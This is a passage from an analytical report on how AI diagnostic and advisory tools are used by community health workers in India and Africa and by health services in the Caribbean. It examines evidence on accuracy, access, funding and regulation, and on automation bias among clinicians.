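Health workers may also turn to a chatbot for clinical advice when nobody has tested it for that purpose. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) describes a chatbot that ASHAs could use to practise difficult conversations about family planning. Several of them suggested asking it for clinical information or playing its audio to patients' families. However, one of the groups in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* found that health workers ignored its chatbot and asked colleagues or searched the web instead.

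The ASHABot study was small and run by the people who built the tool. They interviewed only ASHAs who had asked ASHABot at least ten questions, which left out two of the 20 and probably made the group seem more enthusiastic about it. No later study seems to have examined whether ASHABot changes referrals or patients' health.

### What agreement between a worker and a tool can show

A Ugandan pilot compared an AI system's readings with the judgments of Village Health Teams, the country's CHWs. Whitehead (2026), in *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers*, reports that the system tracks illnesses with fever and that the pilot covered four districts. The CHWs did not see the AI's readings in the first phase, but they do in the second. Whitehead does not give the percentage of agreement or the number of cases.

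The system probably reads malaria tests. Medic (2025), a non-profit that makes software used by CHWs in Uganda and Kenya, announced that it would add HealthPulse AI, a tool that reads photos of malaria test strips. If this is the tool in the pilot, the agreement is about what a strip shows, not whether a child should go to a clinic. A child who is too drowsy to drink should go to a clinic even if the CHW and the tool both correctly read the strip as negative.

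Agreement also doesn't show that either reading is accurate. Suppose a CHW and an AI tool both read the same 1,000 malaria test strips. The result is obvious on 900, and both read it correctly. The other 100 have a faint line that means malaria. Both miss the line on 80 of these, only the CHW detects it on 10, and only the tool detects it on the other 10. They agree on 980 strips, or 98%, but each misses 90 patients with malaria.

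When a test strip can only be read as positive or negative, an AI tool and a community health worker who give the same reading are either both right or both wrong. Their error rates can therefore differ by at most the share of strips on which they disagree. If they agree on 98% of strips, their error rates are within 2 percentage points of each other, but both rates could be 1% or both could be 20%.

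High agreement between the AI and human readers is unsurprising for a test that most people can read. The health organisation PharmAccess used HealthPulse in Kenyan private clinics and pharmacies and reported more than 26,000 tests in ten months. The AI flagged the human reading as wrong in 1% of tests. Without a separate check, some of those may have been the AI's mistakes.

Only an independent standard can settle who was right. *Accuracy of recording of malaria rapid diagnostic test results* (Soebiyanto, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes one used at 16 public health facilities in Uganda. Staff photographed each test strip as soon as a health worker had read it, and an outside panel then read the photographs.

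In the first phase of the Ugandan pilot, the CHWs judged independently because they could not see the AI's reading. High agreement with the AI in that phase therefore cannot show what they will do once they can see it. If agreement rises in the second phase, the CHWs may be correcting their own mistakes or copying the tool, including its errors.

To tell these apart, researchers would need to record each CHW's reading before and after they see the AI's, and compare both with an independent reading. The useful strips are those on which the CHW and the tool first disagree. At 98% agreement, 1,000 strips would include only 20 of these. If the tool were wrong on half of them, researchers would have just 10 chances to see whether CHWs resist a bad reading.

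## What limits access to these tools, and how do the gaps affect who decides?

To use an AI tool, health workers need a working phone or computer and usually an internet connection. Without these, they decide without the tool, as they did before. Where laboratories, medicines and clinics are missing, the tool still gives a result, but nobody can check it or act on it. A score that should send someone for a test can then be treated as the diagnosis.

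### Phones, power and records

PATH's *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports a survey by the Global Health Delivery Project at Harvard of more than 800 clinicians in 90 countries, about 70% of them in Africa and Asia. Over 90% of the clinicians used a smartphone for work, but fewer than half had a computer at their workplace, and only one in four had a device reserved for clinical use. Four in five wanted to learn how to use AI in patient care, but only a third felt confident using it. The barriers they commonly named were poor training, doubts about accuracy, weak support from their institutions and worries about patients' trust.

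The Harvard team concluded that clinicians are willing to use AI but lack training and support. That is plausible, but everyone surveyed belonged to the project's own network. Clinicians who join such a network and answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in AI and better equipped than most. Few of them are likely to be village health workers with basic phones.

Rwanda has closed much of its device gap. Yvan Butera, the minister of state for health, said in September 2026 that more than 54,000 community health workers (CHWs) had smartphones with an electronic record system, according to allAfrica's *How Digital Health Is Helping Reduce Maternal Deaths*. That is over 90% of the CHWs his ministry counts.

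A phone also needs charging, and a flat battery does more harm if the phone has replaced older equipment. The ASHA in Daman who uses the Shishu Maapan app no longer carries a scale, so she cannot weigh a baby if her phone runs out of charge. A worker who relies on a tool most days may be less ready to decide without it than one who never had it.

Most LLM tools send each question to a distant data centre, so they stop working when the connection fails, as sometimes happened at Penda's clinics in Kenya. In an announcement from Jhpiego, Kellen Eilerts of Viamo, which runs information services over ordinary phone calls, said nearly three billion people worldwide remain offline.

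Health records are less common than phones. Fewer than 20% of the clinicians in the Harvard survey used electronic health records, and nearly half still relied on paper. A tool like Penda's, which comments on notes as the clinician types them, cannot work in a clinic that keeps its notes on paper. According to slides on the Kano study by Abaluck and colleagues, many frontline providers keep no records at all.

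Without a patient record, an LLM has only what the worker tells it. If she forgets that a patient had a seizure last month, the advice won't account for it, and neither she nor the software can check. In Kano, the LLM's suggestions about tests improved when the researchers gave it a doctor's account of the patient instead of the health extension worker's. Linked records can also bring another person into the decision. In Rwanda, health centre staff can open the records CHWs make, so a nurse might notice a danger sign that a CHW wrote down but did not act on.

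### A tool that works better in English

India has more than 780 languages, and less than 1% of digitised content is in them, according to PATH. LLMs learn mostly from text in English and a few other widely used languages. PATH cites a benchmarking study in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 12 to 20 percentage points lower on medical reasoning in African and South Asian languages than in English.

A gap of that size can change whether a human check helps. Suppose an LLM gives wrong advice to 15% of patients in English and 35% in a local language, and a health worker overrides half of the wrong advice and a fifth of the right advice in both languages. The table shows the results of this hypothetical example for 1,000 patients in each language.

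| | English | Local language |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions if the worker follows all the advice | 150 | 350 |
| Wrong advice that she corrects | 75 | 175 |
| Right advice that she overrides | 170 | 130 |
| Wrong decisions after her overrides | 245 | 305 |

Her judgment is the same in both columns, but her overrides add 95 errors in English and remove 45 in the local language. A programme that tested the tool only in English might tell its workers to trust it, which would lead to more errors for patients who speak other languages.

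The drop is sometimes smaller. Senior doctors in Rwanda scored LLM answers only slightly lower in Kinyarwanda than in English, but linguists had corrected the transcripts before the models received them. In ordinary use, a speech-recognition program turns the worker's voice into text, and the LLM receives the program's mistakes uncorrected.

The George Institute for Global Health, the University of Oxford and their partners tested SMARThealth GPT, a chatbot that answers ASHAs' questions about pregnancy in Hindi and Telugu. In a simulated visit, a Telugu-speaking ASHA asked about vomiting in pregnancy. The software transcribed the word *vanthulu* as *panthulu*, and the chatbot replied with advice about vaginal discharge.

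The answer confused the ASHA, but it was obviously about something else. If the software drops the word "no" or changes the number of days a child has had a fever, the reply may sound sensible and still be wrong for that child. Even an ASHA who knows the medicine well could miss the error, because it lies in how the software interpreted what she said.

Training speech software on local speech helps. Intron Health, which makes medical dictation software, trained its models on recordings of African accents and tested them with 34 clinicians at eight large Nigerian hospitals. By the company's own figures, the software got fewer than 15% of words wrong in live use and fewer than 8% in controlled conditions. But an error rate just under 15% still means about four wrong words in a 30-word note. The hospital clinicians could read and correct the text, but a worker who speaks to an AI service on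 a basic phone never sees a transcript to correct.

Tools that analyse sounds and images also perform unevenly. The cough analyser TBscreen, for example, missed far more tuberculosis cases in some datasets than in others. An ASHA has no way to tell how well such a tool works in her village, so she cannot know how much to trust a negative result.

### When there is no test, medicine or clinic

In the Andhra Pradesh pilot, 434 people whom the Swaasa app rated at high risk of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease did not get a breathing test, so they had only the app's rating. A clinician who prescribed an inhaler on that basis would have used a screening result as a diagnosis.

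Of the 780 people the app flagged for tuberculosis, 11 had it. If there had been no laboratory to test them, clinicians could have treated all 780, giving 769 of them months of unnecessary drugs, or treated nobody and left the 11 ill. They could also have treated only those who looked sickest, but 4 of the 11 had no symptoms. If they had treated everyone flagged, whoever set the app's threshold would in effect have decided who took the drugs.

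Some tools also recommend care that patients cannot get. Intelehealth, an Indian telemedicine organisation, gave 20 clinicians written cases and let each use an LLM for only some of them. According to its account in PATH's report, diagnostic accuracy improved by 12% and consultations took 47% less time with the LLM. But clinicians did better without the LLM at recommending tests, referrals and patient advice. Some of the LLM's suggestions were based on an ideal standard of care that rural India could not provide.

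This leaves the most difficult part of the decision to the health worker. If an LLM recommends a drug that the clinic has run out of, she has to choose a substitute, change the dose or send the patient elsewhere, and the advice covers none of these. A programme could give the software an up-to-date list of the drugs and tests at each clinic. Some of this information already exists in Rwanda, where Butera said he can see from his office which parts of the country have run out of supplies.

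The same problem affects referral. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) note in the analysis plan for the Kano trial that only a small proportion of primary care patients in Nigeria see a doctor. Advice to see a doctor may therefore mean a long journey or no further care, so the health extension worker has to decide whether to treat a patient she would rather refer.

Before LLMs, one programme in Nigeria and Uganda helped women make the journey to care. *Use of interactive voice response technology to address barriers to fistula care* describes an automated hotline that screened women for fistula, an injury that causes incontinence and usually results from a long labour. The programme also provided transport vouchers and community agents to support the women. A patient navigator does similar work in Goa's lung cancer programme. Rwanda has tried to bring the specialist to the patient instead.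 Its virtual hospital lets gynaecologists watch an operation in a district hospital by video and guide the general practitioner performing it.

Such help can matter more than a better tool, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tool flags 90% of the people with tuberculosis in a district, 60% of those flagged can get a laboratory test, and the clinic has drugs for 80% of those who test positive. If the test is always right, treatment reaches 43 of every 100 people with tuberculosis (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8). A better tool that flags 95% would raise this to 46. Keeping the original tool but testing 70% of the people it flags would raise it to 50.

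### Running the model on the device

A model that runs on a phone or a clinic computer doesn't need a connection. This is easiest with small programs that do one job, such as scoring a cough. LLMs are much larger, and a phone can run only a small version. To save energy and reduce dependence on foreign data centres, PATH suggests small language models and open models such as Llama, which anyone can download and run offline.

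Local models are improving. ICT&health's *On-premise medical AI nears cloud model performance* reported in September 2026 that an AI system running inside a hospital came close to a cloud model in diagnosis. But a hospital can afford far more computing power than a rural clinic, and a CHW's phone has even less. Smaller models may also struggle more with local languages. In the Rwandan question study, even the open model Meditron-70B, which is far too large for a phone, gave unusable answers in Kinyarwanda.

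Working offline also changes who can notice a mistake. Penda's software sent data to a central system, so managers could see which alerts their clinicians left unresolved. When a phone is offline for a week, supervisors can't see the advice it gives, and it may still be using last year's treatment guidelines. A programme can have the phone store each exchange and upload it later so that a supervisor can find patterns of error, but that may be too late for a child whom the tool wrongly advised the CHW to keep at home.

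### A hotline for basic phones

Voice services instead keep the model in a data centre, and users reach it through an ordinary phone call. The news site Techsoma describes one such service, Ask Viamo Anything, which is for the general public and which Viamo first tried in Zambia in 2023. The caller asks a question aloud, software turns the speech into text, an LLM writes an answer using material chosen for that country, and the caller hears it read out. The phone needs a signal and a charged battery but no internet access, and the caller does not have to be able to read.

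Viamo already reaches many people with recorded information. GSMA's *Voice-First Generative AI for Impact* (2025) reports 24.7 million active users in 25 countries in 2024, though this includes anyone who called and listened to at least one key message. In an earlier programme in Nigeria, 14,125 health providers used Viamo's recorded guides to their work, according to Viamo's *Digital Solutions Technical Brief* (2024).

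Some good evidence supports recorded health messages. IPA's *Encouraging Women to Use Call-in Health Information Services Improves Health Knowledge* reports a randomised evaluation in Uganda in which women who used a recorded-message service learnt more about reproductive health and improved their use of iron supplements in pregnancy. However, these results are of little use in judging whether an LLM's advice would be safe, because experts can check every word of a recording before anyone hears it, while an LLM writes a new answer for each caller.

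The Nigerian hotline, which PATH and Viamo call the Community Health Extension Worker Assistant (CHEWA), gives LLM advice to health extension workers about their own patients. PATH's *CHEWA* (2025) describes an earlier study in southern Nigeria in which these workers got good results when they could phone a physician. Physicians have little time to answer calls, so the trial is meant to test whether an LLM can fill that role. PATH also hopes the hotline will reduce unnecessary referrals.

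The call is free for the worker, who listens to the advice and then decides what to do. If the trial reaches its planned size, each worker will use the hotline for roughly 30 patients. The medical experts follow the calls on a dashboard and aim to review each transcript within the hour so they can correct unsafe advice quickly. The workers also complete a satisfaction survey about the service, according to PATH.

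During the trial, the worker decides first, and an expert can step in soon afterwards. This protects patients better than an unmonitored hotline would, provided that the team can find patients who have already gone home. A cheap permanent service would probably be less safe. Checking answers costs far more than producing them, so a government might well keep the hotline and drop the experts, and the trial would not have tested that version of the service.

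No results from the trial seem to have appeared by October 2026, about 15 months after the first patients joined. PATH's December 2025 report draws lessons from a pilot of the hotline but gives no figures on how often the advice was right or what happened to patients. Workers used the hotline effectively only after structured training and with continuous supervision. The developers simplified its menus and let the software remember earlier parts of a conversation. The report also raises concerns about delayed replies and about outside partners storing conversations about patients on their own cloud systems.

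A hotline can also bypass the health worker. Jhpiego and Viamo are developing one in Mozambique for people who care for orphans and vulnerable children. Callers will have to judge the advice without clinical training, unless the service passes difficult calls to a person.

### Who pays, and what the money buys

The LLM itself is cheap to run. It cost about 4 US cents per patient in the Kenyan trial. Penda's 16 clinics see an average of 25,000 patients each a year, so the model would cost a typical clinic about $1,000 a year. Computers, connections, training and supervision would cost extra, and a clinic that still uses paper would need an electronic record system first.

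In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Africa and the communities around them by 2028. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) puts their joint commitment at $50 million in funding and technology, and Lichtenberg (2026) also lists technical support. That comes to $50,000 per clinic, enough to run Penda's model for 50 years. But some of that is technology and staff time, so clinics cannot count on the full amount for phones, solar panels or nurses' training.

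Adegoke (2026) notes in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* that the funding was announced about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the US government's aid agency. Sub-Saharan Africa is short of roughly six million trained health professionals, according to Nairametrics' *Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, OpenAI to deploy AI in African health systems* (2026). If aid cuts close laboratories or interrupt drug supplies, AI tools will identify patients whom clinics cannot treat.

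The plan starts in Rwanda, with Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria to follow. OpenAI supplies the AI systems, and the foundation manages relations with governments. The partners intend to test tools for diagnosis, patient records, appointments and staff training, so some of the tools would have no direct part in treatment decisions. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, went further, telling an audience at Davos that the country would create decision support tools for its more than 60,000 CHWs, Medical Device Network reported. The Rwandan study that should show how well an LLM makes referral decisions has no published results yet.

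Mark Murray of OpenAI still described the plan as a pilot initiative at a later event. In July 2026, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) listed it as a plan that would begin with a pilot in Rwanda. Progress is hard to measure because there seems to be no public count of the clinics using the plan's tools as of October 2026. If the number is still close to zero, the partners would have to add about 37 clinics a month to reach 1,000 by the end of 2028, or about 67 a month to reach 1,000 by the start of 2028.

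Bill Gates argues in allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026) that waiting can also be harmful, because if AI takes its normal course it will go to rich countries, which have the data centres and the customers who can pay. He is probably right about the market, but an early start helps patients only if the tools work in their languages and the clinics can act on the results. The best trial so far, in well-equipped clinics in and around Nairobi, did not show that patients got better.

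Governments will have to decide which tools to keep once donor money runs out. The Gates Foundation has pledged up to $7.5 million over three years for a centre in Rwanda to help AI projects grow, and Nigeria has a similar agreement for $7.5 million. KT Press's *As HealthTech Expands, Africa Faces the Challenge of Scaling Innovation* (2026) reports that African health ministers, investors and technology companies met in Kigali at the end of September to discuss how successful projects could move into public health systems.

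According to the Harvard team, many health ministries lack the expertise to judge whether an AI tool is safe and worth its price, and often leave evaluation and purchasing to outside partners. Those partners then choose the model, the languages it supports and sometimes the threshold at which it flags a patient. The Gates Foundation paid for the Kenyan trial and PATH's report, and it also backs the 1,000-clinic plan, which will use OpenAI's models. Outside partners may choose well, but a ministry that cannot test a tool itself has little basis for refusing it or asking for changes.

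## Who decides when AI is used in Caribbean health services?

When Caribbean health services use AI, they seem to leave the final decision to doctors and trained technicians, but most of the evidence comes from ministers and companies describing their own projects. The best study, from Dominica, measured the accuracy of an eye-screening tool, and the person who decided on referrals was not shown the tool's results. No published trial seems to have measured how health workers in Dominica, Guyana, Jamaica or Barbados respond to AI advice.

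| Tool | Stage | Who decides | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening for diabetes, Dominica | Study in 2021 within the national screening service | A trained grader, who did not see the AI's result | Accuracy in 587 patients |
| Reading of X-rays and other scans, Guyana | In use at two public hospitals by April 2026 | Doctors, according to the health minister | The minister's claim of nearly 99% accuracy |
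| Handheld breast check, Jamaica | Plan announced in May 2025 | Health workers would refer women for hospital tests | No known results |
| AI-enabled scanners at a private centre, Jamaica | In use by August 2026 | Radiologists | Claims of faster scans and sharper images |
| Chest-pain software, Barbados | Pilot at one clinic | Unclear | No known results |

### Eye screening in Dominica

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness. Dominica has screened for this damage since 2005. Some years ago, Eye News reported that many other Caribbean countries had no national programme. *Running a mobile diabetes screening service in Dominica* (Matthew, 2020) describes how an ophthalmic technologist and a nurse run the service on a mountainous island of about 72,000 people. The service reaches roughly 1,500 of the 7,000 adults with diabetes each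 year. Only two public-sector technicians are certified to grade the retinal photographs, and both have other duties.

In *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues (2023) tested Medios AI, which might ease the shortage. A senior grader photographed patients' eyes with a smartphone camera at primary care clinics, read the images on the spot and decided whom to refer. The researchers ran the same images through the software only after the last clinic, so its output could not influence the grader. They counted a patient as needing referral if the grader saw at least moderate damage or swelling at the centre of the retina, or could not read an image.

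| | Grader: needs referral | Grader: does not |
|---|---|---|
| AI: needs referral | 207 | 27 |
| AI: does not | 60 | 293 |

The AI flagged 77.5% of the patients who the grader judged needed referral. Of the 60 it missed, 20 had images that the grader could not read for either eye. The app normally asks for a new photograph when the quality is poor, but the researchers could not use that feature without showing the AI to the grader. Excluding everyone whose images were unreadable for both eyes raises the figure to 81.4%, still well below the 93% that studies in India had reported for the same software and camera.

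The AI also cleared 12 patients whom the grader had classed as having sight-threatening disease. Seven of them had other problems in the central retina, which the software was not trained to find. The grader noticed these while looking for diabetic damage and referred the patients anyway.

The software's threshold also doesn't match Dominica's rules. The programme sends even people with mild damage to the eye clinic, because it can't reliably call patients back every year. Medios AI flags only moderate damage or worse, and for anything milder it reports "signs of DR [diabetic retinopathy] not detected". A nurse who relied on that message would, without any warning on the screen, not refer some patients who should be referred under the national guidelines.

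There is still a good case for using the tool. On the study's figures, nurses who simply followed the AI would need to screen about 1,940 people to find as many patients needing referral as the grader finds by screening 1,500. About 5,500 adults with diabetes go unscreened each year, so a few extra nurses with cameras could easily find more patients than the service does now. This assumes that the nurses take equally good photographs and that disease is about as common among people who have not come forward as among those who have.

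Kemp and colleagues recommend testing the camera and the AI with trained community nurses next. In their study, the grader could have disagreed with the AI by reading the photograph. A nurse who isn't trained to read the photographs could still refer any patient, but would have little reason to doubt a negative result.

### Scans in Guyana

Guyana has gone furthest in putting AI into public hospitals. In the Guyana Times article *Enmore Hospital launches AI imaging to interpret medical images*, health minister Frank Anthony described software at Enmore Regional Hospital, east of Georgetown. It marks an image as normal or abnormal within 14 seconds, points to the abnormal area and offers a preliminary diagnosis. He said the doctor would then read the image and radiologists can verify the diagnosis.

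In another speech, Anthony said the software "decides whether this X-ray is normal or abnormal" (Guyana's Department of Public Information, *AI-driven diagnostic systems to transform healthcare delivery across Guyana*). Both descriptions could be accurate if doctors concentrate on the images the software marks, as they do in Goa. Anthony did not say whether a radiologist has to read every image, or whether anyone has to do so before the patient goes home.

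Anthony's claim about the Enmore system's accuracy is hard to assess. Chabrol (2026), in *Guyana using AI to read X-rays*, reports that Anthony called the system a pilot and put its accuracy at "close to 99%". Anthony cited no study, and an overall figure doesn't show how many sick patients the software wrongly clears. He said that "we have trained the AI using multiple sets of data", but didn't say where the images came from. The announcements don't name the developer either, so outsiders can't look up earlier tests of the product.

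Three months later the government was expanding the system. According to *New system to cut diagnostic wait times*, from Guyana's Department of Public Information, President Irfaan Ali announced that the country had signed up to a programme that would read X-rays, CT scans and MRIs within a minute. Anthony then told Chabrol (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence one-minute analysis of X-Rays, other medical images now available*, that the system was running at Enmore and De Kinderen Hospital, and that Georgetown's main hospital and the other public hospitals on the coast would follow. He added that it would read MRI scans once the public sector had introduced MRI, so public hospitals could not yet use that part of what the president had announced.

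Ali has also said that the tool will substantially cut the cost of interpreting scans (Guyana Department of Public Information, *Govt leveraging AI, robotics and telemedicine to deliver world-class healthcare*). Some of that saving need not weaken the human check. Anthony described software that measures abnormalities and turns a doctor's dictated remarks into a full report, which would save a radiologist time and still leave the judgment to her. But a larger saving would probably require radiologists to read fewer images.

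Guyana is also connecting remote patients to specialists, which keeps a clinician involved. In the north-west, where reaching an X-ray machine can mean a long river journey, Kumaka District Hospital has a new digital X-ray system. *Digital X-Ray commissioned at Kumaka, strengthening advanced diagnostic care in Region One*, from Guyana's Department of Public Information, describes a plan to send the images to radiologists in Georgetown, who would interpret them within minutes. The department's *Health Ministry to establish 80 telemedicine sites by year-end* reports that the government has also opened telemedicine sites, where community health workers and medics can consult specialists at Georgetown's main hospital. Guyana Inquirer reported that the programme began in four Amerindian communities in 2022 and had reached about 130 sites by early 2026.

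The ministry could combine the two approaches by letting software sort the images that arrive in Georgetown while radiologists still read all of them. If the software wrongly marked an X-ray as normal, the patient would wait longer, but a radiologist would eventually read the image.

Georgetown probably does not have enough radiologists for this. In *Guyana Residents, Emory Benefit from Partnership*, a trainee radiologist told the American Board of Radiology that the main public hospital had only one CT scanner, which was often overloaded. The government has since opened six regional hospitals with their own CT scanners, which is good for patients but gives specialists many more scans to read.

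### Breast checks and other tools in Jamaica and Barbados

Jamaica's Ministry of Health and Wellness plans to give health workers a handheld AI tool for checking women's breasts in the community. The ministry's *AI Technology to Enhance Breast Cancer Screening* (2025) describes a quick, radiation-free test. The ministry is introducing the tool with the drug company Roche to help workers identify women who need a fuller examination. Gilian Wharfe, a cancer specialist at the University Hospital of the West Indies, called it an addition to screening.

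The health worker would therefore decide only whether to send a woman for further tests, and hospital doctors would make the diagnosis. A woman whom the tool clears might skip a mammogram (a breast X-ray) that she would otherwise have had. Calling the tool an addition to screening protects her only if somebody tells her that a clear result does not replace the mammogram.

Women whom the tool flags may also struggle to get a mammogram. The Jamaica Cancer Society screened just over 5,000 women in 2025, about half as many as it used to, because its old mammography machine needs more and more repairs. It had raised J$915,000 of the J$50 million it wants for a new machine, according to *Jamaica Cancer Society Seeks J$50M for Mammography Machine*, and Hurricane Melissa had disrupted the appeal. If health workers checked 50,000 women with the new tool and it flagged one in ten, those 5,000 referrals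 alone would take the society about a year to screen at its 2025 pace. The person managing the waiting list would then strongly influence which women were diagnosed in time.

Other AI in Jamaica is built into scanners. The private company Oasis opened an imaging centre in St Andrew with AI-enabled machines that cut MRI scan times by as much as 50 to 60%, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Tufton hails AI-powered imaging centre* (2026). The company's chief executive said that better images help radiologists make more accurate diagnoses. Radiologists interpret the scans, but the software has some influence on what they see. Programs that shorten MRI scans usually build the image from fewer measurements, and a radiologist may not notice if a small detail is lost. The University Hospital of the West Indies has a donated AI-powered ultrasound machine, worth nearly US$100,000, for examining fetuses.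 According to a press release reported in Jamaica Observer's *NHF donates new AI-powered ultrasound machine valued at US$100,000 to UHWI* (2024), the machine would make diagnoses more accurate.

The Urgent Care Medical Centre in Barbados has piloted software from Scopium AI that is meant to predict and diagnose chest pain. In *New AI Technology To Predict & Diagnose Chest Pain*, the Ministry of Health and Wellness presents it as a project that could save lives. It could, but a patient having a heart attack could also die within hours if a doctor relied on a wrong answer and sent them home. That makes it especially important to know how often the clinic's doctors follow the software and how often they are right to do so.

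### Why it is hard to test a tool in a small country

Results were weaker in Dominica than in India, which shows why a country should test a tool on its own patients. But small populations make such tests difficult. To estimate a sensitivity *s* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, researchers need about 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*) / *d*² people who have the disease. Kemp and colleagues expected a sensitivity of 93% and wanted a margin of 5 percentage points, so they needed 100 people with the disease. About 3 in 10 patients at Dominica's screening clinics need referral, so they had to examine 333 patients to find that many.

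Measuring specificity required more patients, and with an allowance for unreadable images, the minimum was 507, about 7% of adults with diabetes in Dominica. For a disease that affects 1 in 200 people screened, the same precision would require 20,000 people, more than a quarter of the country's population.

Caribbean countries could pool their patients in a shared study. Inter-American Development Bank staff describe a regional platform, ONE Caribbean, that is meant to replace separate national efforts with shared digital health projects. In *Data journey map*, Charles, Tulloch and colleagues propose a collaborative process for identifying the data that health AI in the region needs. A pooled study would still have to report results for each place if cameras, patients or referral rules differed much between islands.

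Researchers also need experts to judge which of the tool's answers are right. In Dominica, one grader did this. When senior graders in England read the same images, their agreement with the Dominican grader was good but far from perfect, at 0.69 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The AI correctly cleared 91.5% of patients who did not need referral when judged against the local grader, but 83.7% when judged against the graders in England. Some apparent software errors may therefore be human errors, and the study cannot fully separate the two.

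The English graders checked images for research and did not treat anyone. If a country relied on graders abroad for everyday care, those graders could correct the software's reading of a photograph but would depend on local staff to take a good picture, describe the patient and arrange treatment.

Specialists may also leave, and on a small island a single resignation can remove the only person able to tell when the software is wrong. In the Jamaica Information Service's *Technology Could Strengthen Approaches to Tackling Diseases* (2026), health minister Christopher Tufton called Jamaica a net exporter of health workers and said it was arranging to bring in staff from the Philippines, Nigeria, Ghana and India.

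### What the guidance and the law cover so far

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas, supports AI in health services if governments also provide ethical rules, technical skills and "appropriate oversight mechanisms" (PAHO, *Artificial intelligence within the framework of digital transformation*). In 2024, PAHO published questions about governance, infrastructure, data and financing to help governments judge whether they are ready for AI (CBC Barbados, 2024).

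Jamaica has gone into more detail. The Ministry of Health and Wellness' *AI in Healthcare* (2025) sets out a five-year strategy under which health workers should be able to override AI recommendations "when appropriate". The ministry wants to test models in a range of Jamaican settings, train staff to recognise the limits of AI, collect reports of near misses and keep manual procedures ready in case a system fails. The strategy lists over-reliance on AI and loss of skills among the risks.

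The strategy leaves open who decides when an override is appropriate. This matters because the ministry also wants AI to support "task-shifting" (giving less-trained workers jobs that more highly trained staff now do) and to guide community health workers on home visits. These workers would most often need to override the AI, and might find it hardest to do so well. When the ministry wrote the strategy, it had not yet assessed the country's readiness for AI and still planned to draw up regulations. Tufton has set up an expert council on AI in health care under Rubin Pillay, a professor at the University of Alabama, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Tufton eyes the future* (2025).

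Guyana started using AI in its hospitals before publicly explaining how doctors should check it. At the ministry's seminar with Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, Anthony pointed to the country's new data-protection legislation as a safeguard for patients. *Guyana moving to predictive healthcare through AI*, from the country's Department of Public Information, quotes him on the need for confidentiality.

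Confidentiality rules control who may see a patient's X-ray, but they don't require a doctor to look at it. A data-protection law affects the medical decision only if it goes further, for example by letting patients demand that a person review an automated result. Medical-device rules could also affect the decision by approving software only as an aid to radiologists, which would stop hospitals from using it to replace them. Anthony mentions neither protection in his reported remarks.

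## When is the final say only nominal, and what makes it real?

A health worker's final say is only nominal if she would follow the tool whether its advice was right or wrong. Experiments show that even doctors often accept wrong advice, and community health workers usually have less time, information and training to help them resist it. Programmes can address each of these problems, but hardly anyone has tested the safeguards on frontline workers.

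### Doctors who received wrong advice in Pakistan

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of automation bias among doctors in Pakistan. The results appear in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, ordinary reference sources or both. Half of the doctors could see ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

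Three physicians who did not know each doctor's group scored the doctor's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed set. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Doctors given unaltered advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given the flawed set.

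Those averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, and the altered cases were no harder than the rest, the second group diagnosed about 62% of the altered cases correctly. They usually resisted the errors but misdiagnosed nearly four cases in ten instead of one. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among doctors who read the bad advice.

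The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it does not prove that flawed advice is worse than none. Some of the gap may come from losing the help that correct advice gives. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

These doctors had medical degrees, complete written notes and over twelve minutes per case, with no patient waiting. Community health workers (CHWs) lack most of these advantages, which suggests they would catch fewer errors. But the researchers made half of the advice wrong, far more than a usable tool would get wrong, so the trial shows how doctors respond to bad advice, not how often patients would be harmed.

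### When the worker cannot check the output

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people tend to defer more to software when they are less able to verify its output, and that trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong output. For example, in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

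| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced readers, who could see the whole image, were wrong more than half the time. An ASHA who is given a cough score has nothing comparable to check it against.

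Errors of this kind also affect patients' treatment. *Black Box Warning*, an article about LLMs in infectious disease care, cites a study of automated readings of heart tracings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

Research with ASHAs suggests the same, although it has measured attitudes and responses to invented cases more than actual care. *We Are Tired of Explaining* summarises three earlier studies. In one, ASHAs often treated AI output as infallible. In another, many misread even simple pictures meant to explain a tool's prediction. In the third, ASHAs preferred health advice told as a story, but stories led them to rely on the chatbot uncritically when a case was ambiguous.

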